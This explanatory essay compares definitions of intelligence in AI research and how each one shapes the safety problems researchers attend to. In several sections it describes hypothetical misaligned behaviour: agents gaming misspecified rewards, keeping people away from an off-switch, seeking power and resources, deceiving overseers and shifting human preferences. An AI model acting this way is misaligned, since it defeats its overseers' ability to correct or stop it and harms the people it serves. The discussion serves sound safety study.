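# Definitions of intelligence in AI research and how they frame safety work

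## What a definition of intelligence is for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. Its researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. Many define it as success at achieving objectives. Others define it as the ability to cope with situations that nothing prepared the system for, the way a living thing keeps itself going, understanding that needs no goals, or a list of capabilities. The disagreement matters to AI safety, the branch of research that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, because each definition suggests a different account of how an intelligent machine could go wrong. It is disputed whether researchers choose which safety problems to work on based on their definition of intelligence.

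### Agents, objectives and what can go wrong

A robot that does a family's laundry can illustrate the few terms that much of the debate uses. The robot is an agent, meaning a system that receives information from an environment and acts on it. Its environment is whatever it can sense or affect, such as the laundry baskets, the washing machine and the people in the house. An objective is a standard for ranking outcomes as better or worse. The designer may set one objective while the system holds another. The family wants clean clothes to wear, but the robot learns from a reward, a number it receives at each step as a measure of how well it is doing. Suppose its makers give it one point for every dirty garment it washes. On most days, more points will mean more clean clothes. But as Chen points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the robot could also earn points by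 dirtying clean clothes and washing them again.

The soiled clothes are an example of a misspecified objective, one that differs from what the designers wanted, so that pursuing it well does harm. A more capable robot would ruin more laundry. Failure in new conditions is a separate problem, because a system with a sound objective can still do badly when circumstances differ from those it was trained in. Chen imagines a model that advises a bank on loans. It performs very well on applicants like those it has seen, Japanese men aged 25 to 40, but little better than chance on a 50-year-old American. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace a system, as would happen if the robot learned that it earns nothing while it is off and began keeping people away from the switch. Misuse requires no fault in the machine. A burglar with the right password could have the robot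 report when the family is out. Systems can also conflict with each other. Two robots in one apartment building, each working properly for its own household, might compete for the shared washing machines until nobody's laundry gets done. These categories overlap (a misspecified objective can lead to a loss of control, for instance), but they differ enough that a definition of intelligence can draw attention to one and away from another.

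### Describing, measuring and setting a target

People want at least three things from a definition of intelligence, and a definition that provides one may be useless for the others.

The most familiar purpose of a definition is to describe how people use a word. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, calls this a dictionary definition in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He thinks the dictionary definition of AI is fairly clear: AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is good enough for a journal reviewer deciding whether a submission is in scope, but it gives no direction to someone starting a research project, who cannot aim at everything the field does at once.

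A definition can also make intelligence measurable. The psychologist Edwin Boring took this to its limit in the 1920s when he defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Such a definition yields a number, and numbers are attractive because they can enter into scientific laws, though they do not always do so. Chen recalls the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's warning that psychologists had sometimes specified a quantity exactly, by describing the test for it, and later dropped it because it had no lawful relation to anything else.

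A definition can also set a research target. Wang calls this a working definition. Researchers adopt it to guide their work, and people judge it by what it helps them do as well as by how well it fits ordinary use. Wang thinks everyone who does AI research has a working definition, even those who consider discussing definitions a waste of time, since their choice of goals and tests reveals one. He gives a practical reason for stating it, which is that no technical fix will rescue a project whose design decisions rest on incompatible ideas of intelligence.

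Governments and companies have other uses for definitions, particularly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for AI of roughly human breadth or more that has no agreed definition either. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, distinguishes several of these uses: deciding whether a given system qualifies, giving different groups a shared vocabulary, forecasting when AGI will arrive, and triggering protective action early. The last use matters most for safety and calls for a different standard, because a threshold for precautions can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a threshold on which a contract depends.

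Aguilera Briones then takes the claim that current systems already amount to AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several kinds of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological test batteries or on efficiency in acquiring new skills, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, on sources from 2024 and 2025, and the individual verdicts may not last in a field that moves this fast. The finding that the verdict depends on the definition is more robust.

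### Four criteria for a working definition

If a working definition is a choice, there should be criteria for choosing well. Wang takes his from Carnap, who dealt with a similar confusion over the word "probability" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap's method, which he called explication, is to replace an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one that is useful in science. He held that we can ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, but that it makes little sense to ask whether it is correct, because the original concept was never precise enough to settle the matter. In his example, the everyday concept of "fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower one that departs from the old usage but supports many more general truths about the animals it covers.

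Wang first requires a definition of intelligence to stay close to the word's common use. The concept began as a description of people, so a definition that doesn't fit an ordinary human being is about something else. But it should not depend on traits that only humans have, because that would rule out intelligent animals and machines before anyone had examined them. It also should not be so broad that a list-sorting program counts as intelligent. Wang is willing to ignore some uses of the word, such as when companies call any improved product "intelligent".

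A working definition should also draw a sharp boundary, which is why Wang advises against defining intelligence through words like "mind" or "consciousness" that are just as unclear. If intelligence comes in degrees, as he believes, the definition should help people determine the degree. Mathematics helps, but someone still has to interpret the symbols when applying them to a real system. Some legislation lacks a clear boundary. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) analysed one hundred definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording under which a sundial would be AI, while another third had no definition.

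Fruitfulness distinguishes a working definition from a dictionary entry. With a fruitful definition, researchers can tell which features of human intelligence a machine must reproduce and which they can leave out, and old problems may become easier to solve. The last criterion is simplicity, which Wang values because simple concepts are easier to use. Carnap treated it as little more than a tie-breaker between definitions that do equally well on the other criteria.

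The criteria conflict with one another, and Wang accepts that the final choice is a compromise in which each researcher weights them subjectively. Two people can therefore endorse the same four criteria and still choose different definitions. Safety is not one of the four. A definition that makes a serious danger easier to see would get credit for this only under fruitfulness, and only if the person judging it considers that a fruitful result.

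### Six definitions compared

Chen uses Carnap's criteria, which he takes from Wang, to assess six candidate definitions of intelligence. He wants a definition that permits a fair comparison between humans and AI agents, so he judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can test for the property with reasonable resources and whether higher test scores go with better real-world performance.

| Intelligence as | In its favour | Against it |
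|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Clear wording; a long record of use in psychology and education | Leaves out infants, animals and anyone who cannot take the test; developers can train an AI system for the test alone |
| Solving complex problems | Simple; close to how AI researchers already measure progress | "Complex" means different things for different people and machines |
| Maximising reward | Simple; productive in AI research | Ignores everything except the reward, as with the soiled laundry; human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
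| Adapting to the environment | Simple; popular among experts | Takes in viruses and other very simple organisms; neglects planning; nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiently | Testable; directs attention to a system's design instead of its store of data | Children often learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
| Predicting | Simple and testable; results carry over to real settings | A weather forecasting system would qualify; leaves out acting on the prediction |

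Prediction does better than the other definitions, but Chen does not think it is enough. Someone who predicts rain and leaves the umbrella at home has predicted as well as someone who takes it. He therefore proposes extending the definition to require that an intelligent agent both predict what will happen and use that prediction to its advantage.

Several judgements behind this ranking are debatable. Chen argues, for example, that defining intelligence by external reward favours greedy agents, like a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for more. Yet in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, the goal is normally to maximise total reward over time, and the greedy child does worse on that measure. Chen anticipates part of this reply, saying that an experimenter who looks only at the final total cannot tell foresight from luck. That is a fair objection for a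 single trial, but it is much weaker over a thousand trials, because luck is less likely to explain a high total.

His own proposal also has trouble with the criterion of exactness. Whether an animal that licks its wound is acting intelligently depends, he concedes, on whether the observer believes that licking helps. He defends this as part of the ordinary concept, which may be right, but it gives up some exactness to match common use. He concludes from his definition that the AI agents now in commercial use are not intelligent, because they cannot simulate consequences without a prompt and have no benefit of their own to pursue. The first reason is hard to reconcile with agents that plan long tasks and revise the plan as they go. The exercise is still useful because it makes the reasons for each preference explicit, so others can dispute them one at a time.

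### How little agreement there is

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the best-known inventory of the field's definitions, lists some 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Even the AI researchers' definitions vary. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote of "the ability to solve hard problems", Roger Schank thought that intelligence "means getting better over time", and Kevin Warwick described a mental ability to sustain successful life.

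Legg and Hutter saw strong similarities among the definitions they collected, which commonly treat intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with an environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They regarded learning and understanding as implicit in it, since both help an agent succeed. A researcher who thinks intelligence consists of understanding, whatever it is used for, would not accept that understanding counts only because it helps an agent succeed. Hideyuki Nakashima's definition, which is on their list, also fits theirs poorly because it denies that the standards for doing well exist in advance.

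Surveys give a rough idea of how support divides among definitions. Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, published the first results of a survey by the AGI Sentinel Initiative (AGISI) that asked people to rate nine definitions of intelligence. Chen reports that the most widely endorsed was Wang's, which equates intelligence with adapting under insufficient knowledge and resources, and that 56% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with it. The figure is weak evidence about expert opinion because the respondents selected themselves. In the invitation, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis asked recipients to forward it to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested.

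In a newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which qualities they consider relevant to intelligence, instead of asking about whole definitions. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly from academics. Another 86 people began the questionnaire without finishing it, many stopping just after the background questions, which Højer and colleagues take as a sign that the subject is hard even for people who volunteer to discuss it. Among those who finished, 86% chose generalization as relevant to their notion of intelligence, and about 83% chose adaptability and reasoning. These choices hardly varied with field or seniority. Most respondents (62%) believed that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

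Only 55% chose goal achievement, which is surprising given how many of the definitions in the 2007 collection mention goals. The option's wording may explain some of the gap. Højer and colleagues described it to respondents as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds like narrow specialization. A researcher who equates intelligence with achieving many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings could reasonably have left it unselected.

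## Intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives

Much of AI's formal theory starts from goal achievement, although it was far from the most popular choice in the survey by Højer and colleagues. An objective-based definition measures intelligence by success at achieving objectives. Part of its appeal is that it applies to things as different inside as a crow, a chess program and a company, because people can judge how well each does what it is trying to do without knowing how it works. The definition also explains why memory, reasoning and perception matter, which a list of capabilities does not. They matter because they help their owner succeed, and an unfamiliar ability that helped as much would matter too. The definition is also neutral about which goals are worth having, so people who disagree about values can still agree about who is better at getting what they want.

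### From Aristotle to the AI textbooks

The idea is much older than computers. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle, who held that people take an end for granted and deliberate about the means. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld extended this to uncertain outcomes. He proposed choosing the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced external quantities such as money with utility, the worth of an outcome to the person who gets it. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory a few axioms, such as that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising the expected value of some utility function, but the theorem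 doesn't restrict what that function favours.

Some early AI research tried to reproduce human thinking. According to Russell, however, the notion that won was rationality, and researchers came to regard a machine as intelligent to the extent that "its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives". *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, presents the field in terms of rational agents. Russell calls the resulting practice the standard model: people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner minimises travel cost and a reinforcement learner maximises reward, while control engineers, statisticians and economists solve problems of the same form under other names. (Russell himself now thinks it dangerous to give machines fixed objectives.)

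*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a game to show why the word "expected" matters: on this view, intelligence lies in choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. Within a dozen rounds, any sensible player will be saying yes every time. Unknown to the player, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but only by luck.

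John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for the general public. The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve goals, such as strength or money. His lecture draft *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1988) had already described the aim of AI as machines that surpass humans at solving problems and achieving goals. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he quibbled with an interviewer who spoke of computers imitating intelligence. He related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them.

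McCarthy wrote that there was still no solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. He thought intelligence involves many mechanisms, only some of which AI researchers had worked out, rather than being a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. Chess programs therefore impressed him less than their results might suggest, because they reached grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding.

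His definition also leaves open what it takes to have a goal. For example, it doesn't settle whether a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees has one. Matuschak's note *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence* summarises an answer that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. Whether a system has a goal then depends partly on the observer, which makes it harder to measure intelligence objectively. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by specifying the goal themselves.

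### Why the measure includes a reward

Legg and Hutter wanted to turn their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into an equation. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations back. This exchange alone does not define what counts as doing well or badly. They allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence, so they require a goal.

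The agent then has to find out what the goal is. Building it in would restrict each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language better than even a clever dog can. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do. Along with each observation, the environment sends a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Every agent has the same goal in this narrow sense, but the goal is flexible in a broader sense because the environment determines what earns the reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

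The argument from observability shows only that anyone who tests intelligence through behaviour must give the agent a task, not that intelligence consists in performing it. A teacher has to set a silent pupil an exercise to find out what the pupil understands, but the pupil may have understood all along. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not see how one would define an understanding that never affected performance.

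Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that placing the reward in the environment is awkward, because the physical universe does not provide rewards. People feel pain when they touch something hot because their own bodies interpret the event as bad, which suggests that reward belongs inside the agent. But an agent with full control over its reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they treat that system as part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

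### Building the measure step by step

The measure first requires a score for one agent in one environment. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. The quick agent leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 steps, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Researchers often decide such cases by discounting, shrinking each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay, but the choice of factor is arbitrary and limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and use the agent's expected total reward as its score.

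Because agents are judged on their total reward, short-sighted agents do poorly when larger rewards take longer to reach. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that looks one step ahead stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs to get the larger reward.

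Legg and Hutter's definition covers every environment that a computer program could describe, including those involving chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. With this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average.

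Simplicity needs a measure too, and Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity because there is usually no short program for it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The complete measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

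where:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards;
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1;
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is its weight;
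- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment;
- $\sum$ is the instruction to add up the weighted scores over all the environments.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it performs superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. A crude learner that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

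AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had devised earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It initially treats every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones a higher probability. It revises these probabilities as it makes observations, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating universal intelligence from a sample of environments.

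The measure does not depend on how an agent earns its reward. An impractically large table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. So would a machine with unlimited computing power, although other researchers consider coping with limited resources essential to intelligence. Not all supporters of objective-based definitions want a single number. Russell thinks a single scale is completely inapplicable to AI, since a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program.

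### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a recipe depends on which techniques the cook already knows. Calculating complexity therefore requires choosing a reference machine, a general-purpose computer in the mathematical sense. A toy example with three environments shows how this choice can matter. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in environment A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist earns 0.7 in all three.

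| Reference machine | Complexities of A, B, C | Weights | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.6125 |
| Alternative | 1, 3, 4 | 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.481 |

On the original machine, the generalist scores 0.7 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.6125 and wins. On the alternative machine, the programs for B and C are each one bit longer, so the generalist scores 0.7 × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.481, and loses, even though neither agent has changed.

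Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without a restriction of this kind the effect has practically no limit.

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, such as always doing nothing. They then describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it, which they call hell. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a large weight. An AIXI that uses this machine starts out believing that departing from the policy probably leads to hell.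 It never learns otherwise, because the normal environment and the one containing hell produce exactly the same observations as long as it follows the policy. It will depart only if it expects almost no reward from continuing to follow the policy. Leike and Hutter call these starting beliefs a dogmatic prior. With a bad prior of this kind, an AIXI whose task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones could go on getting only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing.

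An AIXI built around one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a different reference machine supplies the measure's weights. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

One could object that Leike and Hutter chose contrived machines. They agree that the machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a trusted machine, and be simulated by it, with a short additional program. Someone would still have to choose the trusted machine, and the test excludes fewer machines than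 one might hope. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one if the agent is to obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

Changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, so the theory still works for compressing data and predicting sequences. AIXI also still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, though it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Adding a drive to explore helps. An agent called BayesExp, which has such a drive, eventually performs almost as well as possible on average with any reference machine, but it must take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but as a relative theory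 of intelligence.

People can therefore use the measure to compare agents once they have agreed on a machine, but not to choose the machine. The informal definition has the same problem. Anyone who says that a generalist is more intelligent than a specialist has decided how much different environments count, and the phrase "a wide range of environments" doesn't specify this.

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) tries to avoid numerical weights by comparing two agents through an imaginary election, in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no voting method can meet some modest fairness conditions without making one voter a dictator if the number of voters is finite, but such a method is possible with infinitely many voters. The method needs a rule for deciding which groups of environments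 form a winning majority. Mathematicians can prove that suitable rules exist but cannot write one down, and different rules can favour different agents, so an arbitrary choice remains.

### Whether one reward is enough

Legg and Hutter use reward to measure intelligence, while Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, use it to explain where intelligence comes from. Starting from McCarthy's definition, they propose that intelligence and all the abilities associated with it serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment. They think that a simple reward in a rich environment will produce abilities that nobody specifically rewarded. A weaker version of the hypothesis, which allowed a separate reward for each ability, would be easy to satisfy because a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour.

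Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that, to minimise hunger, needs perception to identify good nuts, planning to decide where to hide them, memory to find them again and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, with no reward before the game ended. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned them all together and discovered new opening sequences. Silver and colleagues suspect that the choice of reward hardly matters in a complex enough world. Even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and start a pebble-collecting company.

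On this view, general intelligence requires only one sufficiently rich environment, whereas Legg and Hutter test agents in infinitely many. The two positions are compatible because producing intelligence and measuring it are different tasks. Alexander proves that no single environment can measure intelligence, at least in the deterministic case. For any agent in a given environment, there is another that ignores its observations, performs the same sequence of actions, and earns the same reward. A squirrel's success at storing nuts would therefore not prove that it is intelligent, even though its environment might produce intelligence.

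Some critics think the hypothesis lacks substance. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that Silver and colleagues support it by assertion. They admit that they cannot guarantee how quickly an agent would learn. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since one can always blame a failure on a poor learning method or an overly simple environment. Teaching slides from McGill University present Silver and colleagues' paper as a thought experiment, which seems fair.

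Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number can represent it. Animals and machines usually have several objectives that conflict. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but a weighted sum can make some good compromises impossible to choose. Suppose a delivery robot has three ways to work. The first scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety, and the third is a compromise that scores 0.4 for both. If the weights on speed and safety add up to 1, the compromise always totals 0.4, and at least one of the other two always totals 0.5 or more. No choice of weights will make the robot choose the compromise, even if that is what its owner wants.

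Setting the reward to the lower of the two scores would solve this particular problem. The compromise would win by 0.4 to 0, and the reward would still be one number. But a person might put safety strictly first and consider speed only to break ties, which is called a lexicographic ordering. When safety can vary continuously, no formula that produces a single number can reproduce that ordering.

Developers still use weighted sums. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on AI agents that search for information, adds 0.25 times a bonus for progress in finding relevant material to a score for the final answer. Both the bonus and the answer score run from 0 to 1, so an entirely correct answer always outranks an entirely wrong one. Between those extremes, the answer score does not have strict priority. An answer that scores 0.6 with the full bonus gets 0.85 and beats one that scores 0.8 with no bonus.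 The bonus gives the agent something to learn from when all its attempts at a question earn the same answer score. Losing strict priority may be acceptable for a search agent, but it would be harder to accept if the answer score stood for human safety.

Vamplew and colleagues also dispute Silver and colleagues' view that problems with several objectives are special cases of maximising one reward. They argue that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists can handle single rewards too and is more general. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when their relative importance changes, because it has been learning about all of them, while an agent that receives only the total reward has to start learning again.

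The biological evidence that Vamplew and colleagues offer is more mixed. Animals have many drives, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry, so the value of eating relative to drinking is not fixed. This counts against a constant weighting of drives but does not rule out a single reward whose value depends on the animal's condition. Vamplew and colleagues concede that evolution optimises a single quantity, reproductive fitness, and that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did. They also accept that a single reward is enough for learning, imitation and simple forms of language. They argue that designing several objectives directly is more practical than waiting for an agent to develop them.

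Vamplew and colleagues also make a safety argument, comparing the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Silver and colleagues present the pebble example as an encouraging sign of how intelligence could arise and do not discuss the danger. Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping objectives separate would at least let people inspect and correct the trade-offs an agent has made, but they acknowledge that this would not guarantee control over a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers.

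### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to the book, defines prediction as anticipating what one will observe and steering as bringing about a chosen outcome. In these terms, Chen's forecaster, who expects rain but leaves the umbrella at home, predicts well but steers badly. The stock market predicts company prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate. Each does some of the work of intelligence in a narrow domain, though neither resembles a brain.

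Prediction and steering are separated because prediction has an objective standard and steering does not. For prediction, the scoring rule has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, and she believes there is an 80% chance of a blue sky and a 20% chance of a grey one. If she reports those figures, she can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she claims to be certain of blue, she can expect 0.8, so the rule rewards false confidence. Scoring her by the logarithm of the probability stops this, because certainty about something that turns out to be false then carries an infinite penalty. Under this rule, she does best by reporting what she believes. Developers train AI models to predict with the same rule, and better predictors given the same information tend to converge on the same answers.

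An agent's skill at achieving objectives does not determine which objectives it pursues. For example, two equally skilled generals may fight on opposite sides of a war. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports this point because it describes an efficient agent as having beliefs, which reality can show to be right or wrong, and a utility function, which can favour anything. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more data and computing power will tend to correct an AI's predictions without making it pursue what people want.

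Prediction and steering are two kinds of work a mind does, and they need not be done by separate parts of it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doubt that anyone can make a superintelligence safe by building it only to predict. Predicting the physical world well may require designing an experiment, noticing halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and changing the plan. All of these involve steering, as does deciding what to think about next.

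Their claim that good predictors converge needs a qualification when the predictors also act. Predictors that only observe the same data receive the same corrections, but an agent that chooses its own actions also chooses much of its evidence. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic AIXI, for example, accurately predicts the results of obeying its prescribed policy but remains wrong about everything it never tries. Two such agents could be equally accurate about what they have seen and still disagree about what would happen if they did something new.

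## The safety problems that follow when intelligence means achieving objectives

If intelligence means achieving objectives, an agent with a misspecified objective can still be highly intelligent, and the more intelligent it is, the more thoroughly it will bring about something nobody wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to everyone alive, because the fastest way to find a cure is to test millions of compounds on people. A weaker system with the same instruction might only have suggested some compounds worth testing.

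Researchers have seen small versions of this problem for years. One team rewarded a simulated agent for having few dry tomato plants in view, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong objective from a reward that looks sound. Another team trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. These agents did no damage because they couldn't affect anything outside their simulations.

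### Reasons to stay on and gather resources

Even a harmless objective can give an agent reasons to do things its designers never asked for. A robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so an objective of fetching coffee gives it a reason to stop anyone it expects to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent needs no survival instinct to have this incentive, as long as it chooses whatever best serves its objective. Money, computing power and information also help with almost any objective. Keeping the objective unchanged helps too, because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will end up with fewer if someone reprograms it to want as few as possible.

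Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent similar sub-goals. The best-known arguments for it come from Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) suggests that many if not all of the proposed sub-goals are forms of power or ways of getting it. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. This is nearly the objective-based definition of intelligence, with other people added as possible obstacles. Someone who accepts both definitions will see loss of control as a possible result of success in AI research. Alan Turing drew a similar conclusion in a 1951 lecture, saying that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

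The argument for catastrophe needs further premises, which Tarsney sets out. One is that developers would find it hard to be sure, before releasing an agent, that training had removed its tendency to seek power. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, supports this premise. Another premise is that a superhuman agent that still had this tendency would be dangerous to humanity.

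### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Russell traces the danger to the standard model's reliance on fixed objectives. People can state the objective of a board game completely, but he argues that they have very little chance of stating everything that matters in the wider world, and that a capable machine may take steps in advance to make sure it achieves whatever they did state. The machine needs no consciousness or spontaneous goals to do this. Russell compares the situation to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two, except that a machine that prevents interference would not let its owners undo the objective they gave it.

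Russell thinks the mistake was to apply to machines a definition of intelligence that is reasonable for humans. Humans pursue their own objectives, but it is not rational for them to deploy machines whose fixed objectives may well differ from theirs. He wants machines to pursue people's objectives instead. Since those objectives are in people and not in the machine, the machine has to be uncertain about them and learn from what people do, including their choices, commands, requests and even inaction. Russell and his colleagues formalise this as an assistance game, in which a robot must maximise a reward function that only the human knows.

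Uncertainty about its objective affects what a robot should do only if the robot can learn more about that objective. Suppose a laundry robot thinks it equally likely that its owner values a clean shirt at 10 or at 20. If it can never find out which, it should behave exactly as if the value were 15. If it can find out, asking, watching or waiting may be worthwhile.

Russell calls his proposal a change in the definition of AI, but the new definition is still objective-based. The machine succeeds by satisfying human preferences instead of a formula that someone wrote down, and the hard part becomes working out what people prefer. People make mistakes, and a machine that assumed the loser of a chess game was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. Preferences also conflict between people and change over time. A machine could make its job easier by gradually changing what people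 want. Russell also admits that a solution would not stop someone from deliberately deploying an unsafe design.

### The off-switch game

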